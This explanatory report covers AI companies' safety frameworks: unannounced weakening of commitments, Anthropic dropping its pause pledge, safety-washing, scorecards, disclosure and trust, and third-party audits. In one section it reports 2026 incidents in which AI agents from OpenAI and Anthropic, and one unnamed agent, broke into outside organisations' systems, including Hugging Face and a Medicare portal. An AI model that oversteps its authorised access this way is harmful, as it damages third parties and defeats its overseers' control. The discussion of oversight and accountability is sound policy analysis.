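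Next, Zhu asked whether someone who had read only the company's account would know that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. Suppose a company wrote that it had made its safeguard requirements "less prescriptive" but did not say which requirements had changed. Under the strict measure, Zhu counted these changes as silent because a reader could not identify them. Under the lenient measure, they were not silent because the company had mentioned the kind of commitment involved.

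The table covers the eight revisions for which the company published an account.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict measure | Silent, lenient measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
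| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Of the 392 material changes, 252 (64 per cent) were silent by the strict measure and 118 (30 per cent) by the lenient one. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

Some of the unannounced changes were important. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by an example, a doubling of the earlier rate of progress in AI research. It removed that figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. OpenAI had committed to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. In the next version it kept only a discretionary clause on outside testing, and none of the 12 items in its list of changes mentioned this.

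About three-quarters of the existing commitments that changed became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, and with those included, the share of all changes is just under half. Neither figure shows whether the frameworks as a whole became weaker, because a new commitment may matter much less than one that the company removed.

Companies were less likely to announce a change when it weakened a commitment than when it strengthened one. By the strict measure, they did not announce 70 per cent of weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent of strengthened ones, and the difference went the same way in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu's statistical test treats every change as independent, but changes in the same revision share an author and an announcement, so the test makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The consistency across revisions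 still supports the result.

The study's coding is a more serious limitation. A version of the AI model Claude did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed the disputed cases. Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. The later checks also used Claude models, and no second person coded the changes independently. The codes from two of these models matched Zhu's final codes only moderately on whether a company had announced a change, though their overall rates were within a few points of Zhu's. The result also depends on how finely the documents are divided. When Zhu counted changes by section instead of by commitment, the silent share by the strict measure fell to 49 per cent.

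Zhu recommends that companies list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. California requires large AI developers to justify material changes within 30 days, and the European Union's code of practice requires an explanation of how and why a framework changed. Under either set of rules, a company can describe its changes in general terms without listing each one. The share of changes that companies did not mention was 60 per cent for revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67 per cent afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect.

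### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic announced the best-known revision openly. In earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it pledged to pause development and release if a model became dangerously capable before the company had adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

The main reason Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives against pausing alone is that the danger depends on all the leading companies. If Anthropic paused while less careful competitors continued, those competitors would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

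Anthropic also argued that one company alone might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards. RAND, a research organisation, had found that no company could yet secure a model well enough to stop the most capable states from stealing it. Ambiguous test results also made it hard for Anthropic to persuade other companies or governments that a model had crossed a danger threshold.

Anthropic still commits to delaying in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up AI research. If it has a significant lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. It makes no such commitment for a close race against a careless competitor, which was its stated reason for changing the policy.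 It later added a sentence clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a list of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy organisation GovAI, welcomed both. They disliked the new policy at first, but changed their minds, partly because Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and partly because the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause. They also noted that Anthropic would still set its own goals and judge its own progress.

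Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, praised the company for admitting the change in advance but argued that people had relied on the pledge when deciding whether to support Anthropic or work there. The post quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalling that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger had once told a doubter that the conditions for a pause were very clear. After the change, he said he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them.

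From its second version, the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund therefore considered the pledge conditional from the start, but they thought Anthropic had let people believe it was binding. Habryka agreed that the company should abandon an unworkable policy, but thought people should still hold Anthropic to account for breaking its promise.

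Anthropic's argument about competition is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it. They would have to know how much safer the world is with Anthropic among the leaders, and the company has a large commercial interest in believing that its presence helps. The same argument could justify releasing almost any model, since some competitor will usually take less care. On the other hand, a company that only wanted to look good could have kept the pledge until it became a burden and used the exception then.

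The announcement did not cover every change either. By the lenient measure, Zhu found that 27 of the 86 material changes in version 3.0 were silent, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of several smaller revisions, but not of this one.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to expert reviewers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. Someone who read only the companies' current frameworks could not know this.

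### Safety-washing and decoupling

Safety-washing means presenting a company as more careful about safety than its conduct warrants. The word is modelled on greenwashing, a term first applied to hotels that asked guests to reuse towels to help the environment, which also saved the hotels money on laundry. By 2023, writers on AI risk were using "safety-washing" for companies that, for example, publicised a safety team but gave it little power. They worried that it would make the public feel safer than it was. Safety-washing also gives companies less reason to become careful, because they already get credit for it.

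An outsider who accuses a company of safety-washing needs evidence of both its claims and its conduct, but companies mostly publish claims. In the White House study, only Google and Inflection had published enough to show that their trust and safety teams had adequate resources or authority. The other 14 companies may have had powerful teams that they never described.

In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a related pattern that does not require deception. They argued that organisations adopt policies, committees and reports partly because society expects them. If these would interfere with daily work, an organisation may keep them separate from that work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. For example, a university might keep a detailed teaching policy because inspectors expect one, while its lecturers, few of whom have read it, teach as they always have.

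An AI company could decouple its safety framework from its work in the same way, even if everyone involved is sincere. The policy staff might write a careful document, while the engineers, who have a deadline, decide the difficult cases without using it.

Zhu thinks decoupling explains why companies are quieter about weaker commitments than about stronger ones. A rival explanation comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which found that specialised staff each saw only part of the problem, so nobody saw how far the organisation had strayed from its own standards. If the people who summarise a revision know only part of it, they will omit some changes, but they should omit weakened and strengthened commitments about equally. Zhu does not claim that companies hide bad news on purpose, since the people who write the summaries may just be enthusiastic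 about the new measures.

The uneven announcements are only indirect evidence of decoupling. Zhu compared what companies said about their frameworks with the frameworks themselves, whereas Meyer and Rowan wrote about the gap between an organisation's rules and its work. A company could announce its revisions well or badly whether or not it follows its rules.

### Do scorecards grade safety or disclosure?

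Few people have time to compare 43 versions of safety frameworks, so several organisations publish scores or grades. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, including how they build them and how people use them. It does not grade safety. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data and the computing power they used for training.

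Stanford HAI explains that the researchers changed their criteria in 2025 for the first time. They also added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, so the 18-point fall does not show that companies became less open by that much. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Adding other companies cannot explain that drop, though the new criteria may explain some of it.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists 13 companies. Seven, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own transparency reports. The researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic.

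The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices. It aims to put pressure on their reputations by making those practices visible and easy to compare. The institute warns the public about extreme risks from AI, and it recruits a panel of independent experts to do the grading. In the summer edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

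According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, the panel grades companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preventing disasters that threaten humanity), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The panel uses public data and information from the companies. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of the eight companies then in the index answered the survey for the December 2025 edition.

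These grades therefore partly reflect safety and partly disclosure. Under "information sharing", a company earns credit for disclosure itself. Under "risk assessment", reviewers try to judge the work but can see only what the company has described. A company could raise its grade by improving its tests or by describing its existing tests more fully. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns against treating the scores as certificates of how safely particular models perform.

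The reviewers can still identify some weaknesses from documents. In December 2025, every company got a D or an F for existential safety, and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that the companies lacked a plan for safely managing AI more capable than humans. A company could have a secret plan, but if the plan were convincing, the company would gain a great deal by publishing at least an outline. The lack of a published plan is therefore fairly good evidence that a company hasn't done the work.

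A company's rank also depends heavily on what the scorers look for. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* compares public priorities with the disclosures of 1,002 of the largest US-based companies in August 2026. Only Salesforce disclosed something on all nine issues that Just Capital chose, such as human oversight and the effect of AI on jobs. In the White House study, which used different questions and an earlier cut-off, Salesforce met half the requirements and scored zero for protecting model weights.

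Of the 1,002 companies, 498 disclosed nothing on any of the nine issues. Most of these companies use AI but do not develop the leading models, so the figure is weak evidence about AI labs. The content of the disclosures may be more revealing. The most common disclosure, at 26 per cent, was that the board oversees AI, and 119 companies disclosed only that. Only 10 per cent had published a policy or principles on preventing harm, deception or manipulation.

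Just Capital also surveyed 1,000 adults, and 72 per cent supported pausing or slowing AI development so that people could evaluate each new model more carefully. Asked which concern they most wanted companies to address, 21 per cent of those supporters chose data privacy and security, and 20 per cent chose harm from AI or loss of control over it. Companies therefore disclosed relatively little on one of that group's two main concerns. Announcing a board committee is easy and commits a company to very little.

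### How should outsiders read silence?

In theory, a company that does good safety work should want to disclose it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why in 1981. Suppose five companies do safety work of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is best. Each can prove its quality at no cost or say nothing, but it cannot lie. If the public assumes that a silent company is average, it rates that company a 3.

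Companies 4 and 5 do better by disclosing. That leaves companies 1, 2 and 3 silent, with an average quality of 2. Company 3 now gains by disclosing, which lowers the average of the silent companies to 1.5. Company 2 then discloses as well, leaving only company 1. The public can correctly infer that its quality is 1, even though it has disclosed nothing. Economists call this process unravelling.

Unravelling can stop early if disclosure harms the company that discloses, perhaps by helping competitors or attackers. Suppose each company that discloses loses the equivalent of 1.2 points. Company 5 still discloses, and then so does company 4. The remaining companies average 2, so company 3 would gain 1 point by disclosing and lose 1.2. It stays silent, as do the two worse companies. The public should then rate each silent company at 2, and would be wrong to treat them all as the worst.

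Unravelling also requires a sceptical public. If people always rated silence at 3, companies 1 and 2 could stay silent and receive more trust than they deserved. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment published in 2021. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

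Senders mostly revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. When a sender stayed silent, receivers tended to guess too high, so senders benefited from withholding low numbers. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, which suggests they were taking advantage of this lack of scepticism. Receivers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing.

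The public seldom gets such feedback about AI safety, so people have little chance to learn how much to distrust a company's silence. The receivers in the experiment also knew that the sender had a number and chose to withhold it, but someone who has never heard of system cards will not notice that a company has not published one.

Scorecards can help outsiders by showing where companies have published nothing. When Wang and colleagues gave zero for missing evidence, they came close to the sceptical reading of silence recommended in the theory. This is reasonable where disclosure is easy and safe. For example, a company that wants outsiders to report faults in its models should want to advertise a reward for doing so, yet eight of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment. A zero for the security of model weights is harder to interpret, since a careful company may have good reasons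 to say little.

### The companies' reply

AI companies cite confidentiality as part of their explanation for not publishing some information. Anthropic's policy lists four reasons for removing material from the public versions of its risk reports: to comply with the law, to protect its intellectual property, to keep dangerous information from people who would misuse it, and to protect someone's privacy. Not all of these reasons serve the public. When a company withholds a training method to keep it from competitors, the company usually benefits most.

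The need for secrecy also varies with the information. A company can explain what test result would make it hold back a model and still keep the test questions secret. Anthropic has revealed that it has a programme against insider threats without describing how the programme catches people. In the White House study, each of the three points for protecting model weights was earned by at least one company, so the companies that missed a point could probably have published more.

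Confidentiality does not justify a company changing its published framework without announcing it. Both versions are public, so a list of the differences would reveal nothing new to a thief or a competitor. Making the list would also take little work, since software can mark the changes automatically.

The companies' other defence is that their policies should change as they learn more. They are right that a framework from 2023 could not anticipate everything models can do now, and an informed observer would worry more about a company that never revised its framework than about one that did. But outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company is learning or backsliding. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It then extended the deadline to six months, saying this would prevent rushed and poorer tests.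 The explanation is sensible, but a company that just found the deadline inconvenient could have given the same one.

A full account of changes at least lets outsiders ask the right questions. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic published a marked-up copy, so readers could see that it had relaxed the requirement in the same month it began applying the standard to its models. They still could not tell whether the company had decided that the old requirement was unrealistic for any developer or had failed to meet it in time.

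## What do a clean record and a disclosed failure do to trust?

Outsiders who cannot judge an AI company by its documents can still look at its record. But years of running powerful models without a serious accident are only weak evidence that a company is careful, because serious accidents are rare even at careless companies.

### What three clean years are worth

Suppose a careful company has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 5 per cent chance. An outsider has no idea which kind a particular company is, and starts with even odds. The chance of getting through three years without an accident is 0.99³, or 97.0 per cent, for a careful company and 0.95³, or 85.7 per cent, for a careless one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a company with three clean years is careful is

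0.970 / (0.970 + 0.857) = 0.53, or 53 per cent.

The outsider has learned almost nothing. If the company instead has an accident within a single year, the chance that it is careful falls to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) = 0.17, or 17 per cent.

At these rates, a company would need about 39 clean years to make up for one accident. It would need about 53 to raise an outsider's confidence from 50 to 90 per cent, and ChatGPT is only about four years old. The rates are invented, but an outsider will learn little from a few clean years whenever the accident is unlikely at both kinds of company.

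A real company's clean record is probably even weaker evidence, because outsiders may not hear of every accident. If careless companies could hide four accidents out of five, their visible accident rate would drop from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the same as a careful company's, and outsiders would learn nothing from a clean record. The danger also changes as companies build more powerful models, so a safeguard's success in 2023 doesn't show that it can restrain the models of 2026.

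Smaller failures are more informative because they happen more often. Suppose a careful company has a 20 per cent chance of a near miss each year and a careless one has a 60 per cent chance. Three years without a near miss would raise the chance that a company is careful from 50 to 89 per cent. But outsiders seldom hear about near misses, and those who do may draw the wrong lesson. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a space mission. People rated a manager whose mission escaped disaster by luck nearly as highly as one whose mission simply succeeded, though both made the same decisions.

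### Why prevention earns little credit

Elections provide a lot of evidence on whether people reward prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares US government spending on natural disasters with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004, county by county. It separates relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. It compares each county with itself over time and allows for national swings, so lasting differences between counties cannot explain the results.

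Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on their votes. When the government raised relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle, and about $15 over all future years. These estimates are rough, and the published standard error implies a 95 per cent range of about $1.60 to $13 for the $7 figure. From 1985 to 2004, the government nevertheless spent almost 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness.

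Healy and Malhotra considered several explanations. One is that voters cannot see what a flood would have done without the new levee, just as outsiders cannot see what would have happened without an AI safeguard. Another is that the benefits may arrive after the president has left office. But voters gave no credit for projects that began and ended within a single term, and they did not reward large projects more than small ones. The clearest difference was between money for individuals and money for shared purposes. In the table, the effect is the change in vote share, in percentage points, when spending per person (plus one dollar) grows about 2.7-fold.

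| Kind of spending | Effect on vote share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Relief paid to individuals | +0.522 | 0.129 |
| Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris | −0.051 | 0.160 |
| Preparedness paid to individuals | −0.130 | 0.514 |
| Preparedness for shared purposes | −0.101 | 0.087 |

An effect smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be chance, so only the first row shows a clear effect. Voters gave no detectable credit for clearing debris, although anyone could see the debris and the work. The study therefore does not establish that voters ignore prevention because its results are invisible, since they may just like receiving money. The third estimate is too imprecise to show whether people would reward preparedness if the government paid them for it.

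AI safety work is closest to the last row, since people receive no payment when an attack is prevented. If the public judges AI companies as voters judge presidents, a company should expect little credit for preventing harm, whichever explanation is right. The comparison is imperfect, because people choose a president for many reasons and may judge an AI company more directly on safety.

Some other studies have found more public support for preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 article by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found more support than legislators typically assume. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study by Bechtel and Mannino, who traced opposition to preparedness spending to missing or mistaken information about its advantages over relief. A company might therefore gain some credit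 by explaining what its safeguards are for. But people can value prevention when asked about it and still not base their votes on it.

The year-2000 computer problem is a case of prevention that looked needless afterwards. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Critics called the money wasted, noting that countries that did much less also had few problems. Defenders replied that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from repairs that software makers had made for everyone. Nobody could settle the argument by observing what would have happened without the repairs.

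### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He asked college students to imagine living near a nuclear power station and to rate how much each piece of news would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news generally had a larger effect than good news. One of the few items that raised trust substantially was a local board with the power to close the plant.

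Slovic gave several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. An accident is a definite event that people notice, while a day without one is not news. People also give bad news more weight and find its sources more believable. Once they distrust an organisation, they avoid it or interpret its later conduct in that light, so they have few occasions to change their minds.

Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. In the example of the two companies, an unbiased outsider should let one accident outweigh a decades-long clean record. People are biased only if they react more strongly than the evidence warrants, and Slovic did not measure that. The students in his study also predicted their reactions to imaginary news, which may differ from their reactions to a real accident.

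Later research suggests that how much bad news outweighs good news depends on what people already believe. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon tested this in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004) by surveying 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect overall, but most people in Britain already opposed such food. Respondents with clear views, for or against, tended to interpret events in line with those views. Among people in the middle, bad news still had more effect than good news.

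If the same is true of AI, a failure may do little to change the views of people who already distrust the companies, because it only confirms what they thought. It could matter more to people without a firm view, and most Americans have no opinion of Anthropic, for example. But having no opinion is different from weighing the evidence and reaching a middle position, so the British result may not apply to them.

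Lying about a failure can damage trust for longer than the failure itself. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had people play a game in which they decided how much money to entrust to a partner. When the partner kept the money, trust collapsed but recovered after several rounds of good behavior. When the partner had also deceived them, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology and a promise to do better. The players learned after each round how their partner had behaved, but the public seldom learns this about AI companies' safety work.

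### Who disclosed the incidents of 2026

In 2026, the public learned of several failures by AI companies in different ways. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then made this public.

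OpenAI could not control whether people heard about the attack. It could only decide whether to admit that the agents were its own, and investigators might have traced them anyway. Its admission deserves some credit, but less than it would if nobody else had noticed the attack.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests, in incidents going back to April. This disclosure looks more voluntary than OpenAI's, but it came ten days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack, when silence had probably become riskier for every AI company. Google confirmed an incident only after the press had reported it.

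The slowest known disclosure concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An AI agent entered one of its online portals in June, but the Australian government did not receive a report until 10 September, at least ten weeks later. The delay is easier to excuse if the developer discovered the entry only in September than if it had known since June.

To judge a delay like this, outsiders need to know both when the failure happened and when the company noticed it. A company that hardly watches its agents can truthfully say it reported every failure on the day it found it, so prompt reporting after a late discovery may reflect both honesty and poor monitoring.

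### Does it help to announce a failure first?

Researchers call it "stealing thunder" when a person or organisation announces its own bad news before someone else does. The term comes partly from studies of trials, in which a lawyer may tell the jury about a client's criminal record before the prosecution can. In *Stealing Thunder* (2005), Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen applied the idea to organisations in a crisis and found that people considered an organisation more credible when it announced the crisis itself than when they learned of it from another source.

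Bob Fennis and Wolfgang Stroebe found a similar result in *Softening the Blow* (2014), a set of experiments on companies. People thought a company more trustworthy when it revealed its own failure, and the benefit was larger for companies that already had a poor reputation. AI companies may therefore gain more from candour than better-liked firms do.

The benefit of disclosing a failure may disappear if people suspect the disclosure is a tactic. In a 2003 mock-trial study, Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams had the opposing lawyer tell jurors that the early admission was a tactic, and the admission stopped helping. Critics of AI companies could similarly tell the public that a disclosure was meant to control the story.

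These studies compare a company that announces a failure with one that somebody else exposes. An executive deciding whether to announce a failure also considers the possibility that nobody ever finds out. Suppose public trust in a company is 60 out of 100 when the public knows of no failure, 50 if the company announces one, and 35 if a journalist exposes one. If the chance of exposure is *p*, staying silent leaves the company with average trust of 60 − 25*p*. Silence therefore preserves more trust on average whenever *p* is below 40 per cent, even though exposure lowers trust by 25 points and an announcement lowers it by only 10.

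Outsiders are likely to learn of a failure when another organisation has been attacked, because that organisation may find traces in its own systems. They are much less likely to learn of it when an agent misbehaves inside the company and does no damage elsewhere. Companies therefore have the most reason to disclose failures that outsiders would probably have discovered anyway. A company gives better evidence of honesty when it reports a failure nobody else could have found.

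### Did public opinion move?

No pollster appears to have asked about trust in AI companies in the same words just before and just after the incidents, but several repeated questions about AI itself. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives Quinnipiac's results from March, which can be compared with those from September. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports a later wave, from 1 to 5 October.

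| Answer | Earlier wave | Later wave |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times) | 36%, August | 39%, September |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55%, March | 53%, September |
| Unfavourable view of AI (Navigator Research) | 51%, September | 45%, October |

The September figure was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin for the change is roughly 4 points, so the rise could be chance. Both polls came after the attack on Hugging Face, so comparing them can't capture any immediate effect it had. If the rise was real, it could equally reflect Coxon's resignation or the companies' own calls for a slowdown.

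Quinnipiac's question is a better test because it was asked once before the summer and once after. The share expecting more harm than good fell by 2 points, and the share expecting more good than harm stayed at 34 per cent. Sampling error could hide a small worsening in opinion, but a large one is unlikely.

The share of people with a favourable view of AI had risen from 42 to 46 per cent by Navigator's October poll, matching the share with an unfavourable view. The poll followed a White House meeting at which President Trump argued that AI companies should regulate themselves, but 59 per cent of respondents had heard little or nothing about it.

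Navigator's results for two groups show how quickly such numbers can change. Among Republicans, favourable views led unfavourable ones by 17 points in December 2025, trailed by 1 point in September and led by 15 points in October. Men aged 55 and over followed a similar path. The warnings about AI in September may have worried these groups briefly, or the September sample may have been unusually negative. Polls of small groups vary a lot by chance, and it would take two more waves to tell which explanation is right.

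Comparing results from different pollsters can give a false impression of dramatic change. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), a poll from October, 57 per cent thought AI was bad for society, 18 points more than in the Reuters/Ipsos poll three weeks earlier. But half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or did not answer, while almost everyone in the ABC poll chose a side. Roser makes the same point about wording, noting that 37 per cent of people in a Pew survey chose a middle answer when offered one. The ABC poll also found that 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems. The summer's news may partly explain that figure, but there is no earlier poll in the series to compare it with.

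Views of AI had been getting worse for years before these incidents. When Pew first asked in 2021, people more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those more excited than concerned by about two to one, according to Roser. By June 2026, the month before the attack on Hugging Face, the ratio was over five to one, though Pew had changed the question's wording slightly.

Later polls add little. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports that 33 per cent had confidence in such leaders in November. It gives no earlier figure, and the question covers far more than AI companies. A November Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war*, covered which party had the better approach to regulating AI, not opinions of the companies.

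The incidents may have changed few minds because so many people already distrusted AI companies. They may also have lowered trust in OpenAI or Google without changing what people thought of AI in general, and none of these polls would detect that drop. To find out, a pollster would have to ask about each company by name, before and after the news, and ask whether people had heard it.

### The penalty for looking

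A company that looks hard for failures and reports them can seem worse than one that looks less. Suppose a careful company's agents exceed their instructions ten times a year and a careless company's agents do so twenty times. The careful company monitors its agents closely, so it finds and reports eight of its ten cases. The careless company finds and reports two of its twenty. Someone who counts the reports will conclude that the careful company has four times as many failures, when it has half as many.

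In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), the management researcher Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital units and expected the better-led teams to make fewer. Those teams had more errors on record. Edmondson concluded that their nurses were more willing to report mistakes because they did not expect their managers to punish them.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several failures from 2026, while some of their competitors disclosed none. Those competitors may have had better safeguards, weaker agents or fewer people checking the logs. A careless company with many failures could also claim that its long list of disclosures proves it checks thoroughly. The number of disclosed failures is therefore poor evidence of whether a company is safe or unsafe.

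Outsiders can learn more by asking how each failure came to light. If a company's own monitoring caught an agent before it reached anyone else's computers, the company was at least watching. If the victim or a journalist found out first, the monitoring was probably too weak. Outsiders can also check whether a failure recurred after the company claimed to have fixed it, because a repeat is hard to attribute to diligent searching.

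### How aviation protects people who report

Aviation faced this problem in 1974. That December, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

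The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started a reporting programme the next year. But pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers still send accounts of what went wrong to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts may call the reporter for details, then remove names and other identifying facts before adding the account to a public database. They also alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards. The FAA does not use the reports to punish the people who sent them, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has no recent violations. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

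A pilot who reports a mistake is no worse off than one who keeps quiet, and sometimes better off. But NASA warns against using the number of reports to measure how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to report. The database makes flying safer, but passengers cannot use it to rank airlines by how much they deserve trust.

A similar system for AI could help companies learn from one another's near misses. Reports would be harder to keep confidential, because there are thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI companies, and an engineer at one of them might easily guess which competitor a report described. The system would also have to protect companies, not just employees, since a damaging report can hurt a company even if nobody punishes the engineer who wrote it.

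Confidential reporting would not suit the break-ins of 2026. They were closer to accidents than to near misses, because the agents entered other people's systems. Hugging Face and the Australian government needed to know as soon as possible whose agents had been in their systems and what the agents had done there.

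## Can outside checkers judge in the public's place?

People who cannot judge an AI company's safety work can rely on someone who can. Few airline passengers, for example, could inspect an engine, but they assume that a competent inspector has done so and could have grounded the aircraft. A third-party audit, in which an independent body with access to non-public information checks a company's claims and practices, could do something similar for AI. People would then have to decide whether they trust the auditor rather than the company.

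An outside auditor would start with more public trust than an AI company. In Anthropic's survey, nearly three times as many people trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI as trusted AI companies. But the public can't see most of an auditor's work either. Someone who reads that an auditor found no serious problems cannot tell whether the auditor searched for three months or an afternoon, so an audit is itself a credence good. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), which draws on a survey of 152 people in the field and interviews with ten industry leaders, notes that AI audits remain poorly defined and that claims to have passed one are difficult to verify.

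### What a full audit would involve

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a much more demanding kind of audit for companies whose AI is no more than a year behind the most advanced. Auditors would verify what a company says about its safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. If a company said that only 40 employees could copy its most powerful model, an auditor would check that number against the access records, then judge whether 40 is too many.

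The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. It would examine the whole company, including its security and its own use of AI.

Auditors would need access to the models' internals, the training process, records of how managers made decisions, and staff. They would also see how the company divides its computing power, which could help settle whether visible safety work takes resources from hidden work. To protect secrets, a few auditors might read sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI tool might summarise material that no outsider should see.

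Auditors get better evidence when it does not all come from the organisation they are checking. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a review of audits in other fields, notes that people are far more likely to pay the tax they owe when banks and employers report their income than when they report it themselves. An auditor of an AI company could similarly ask a data centre's owner how much computing power the company had used, and compare the answer with the company's records.

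Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for advanced AI. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception, so for now a company that set out to deceive its auditor might succeed. Most people would probably hear only that the company had passed an audit, and not at what level.

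An outside checker's conclusion can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. The proposal therefore combines periodic reviews with automatic monitoring, and findings expire when the facts behind them change.

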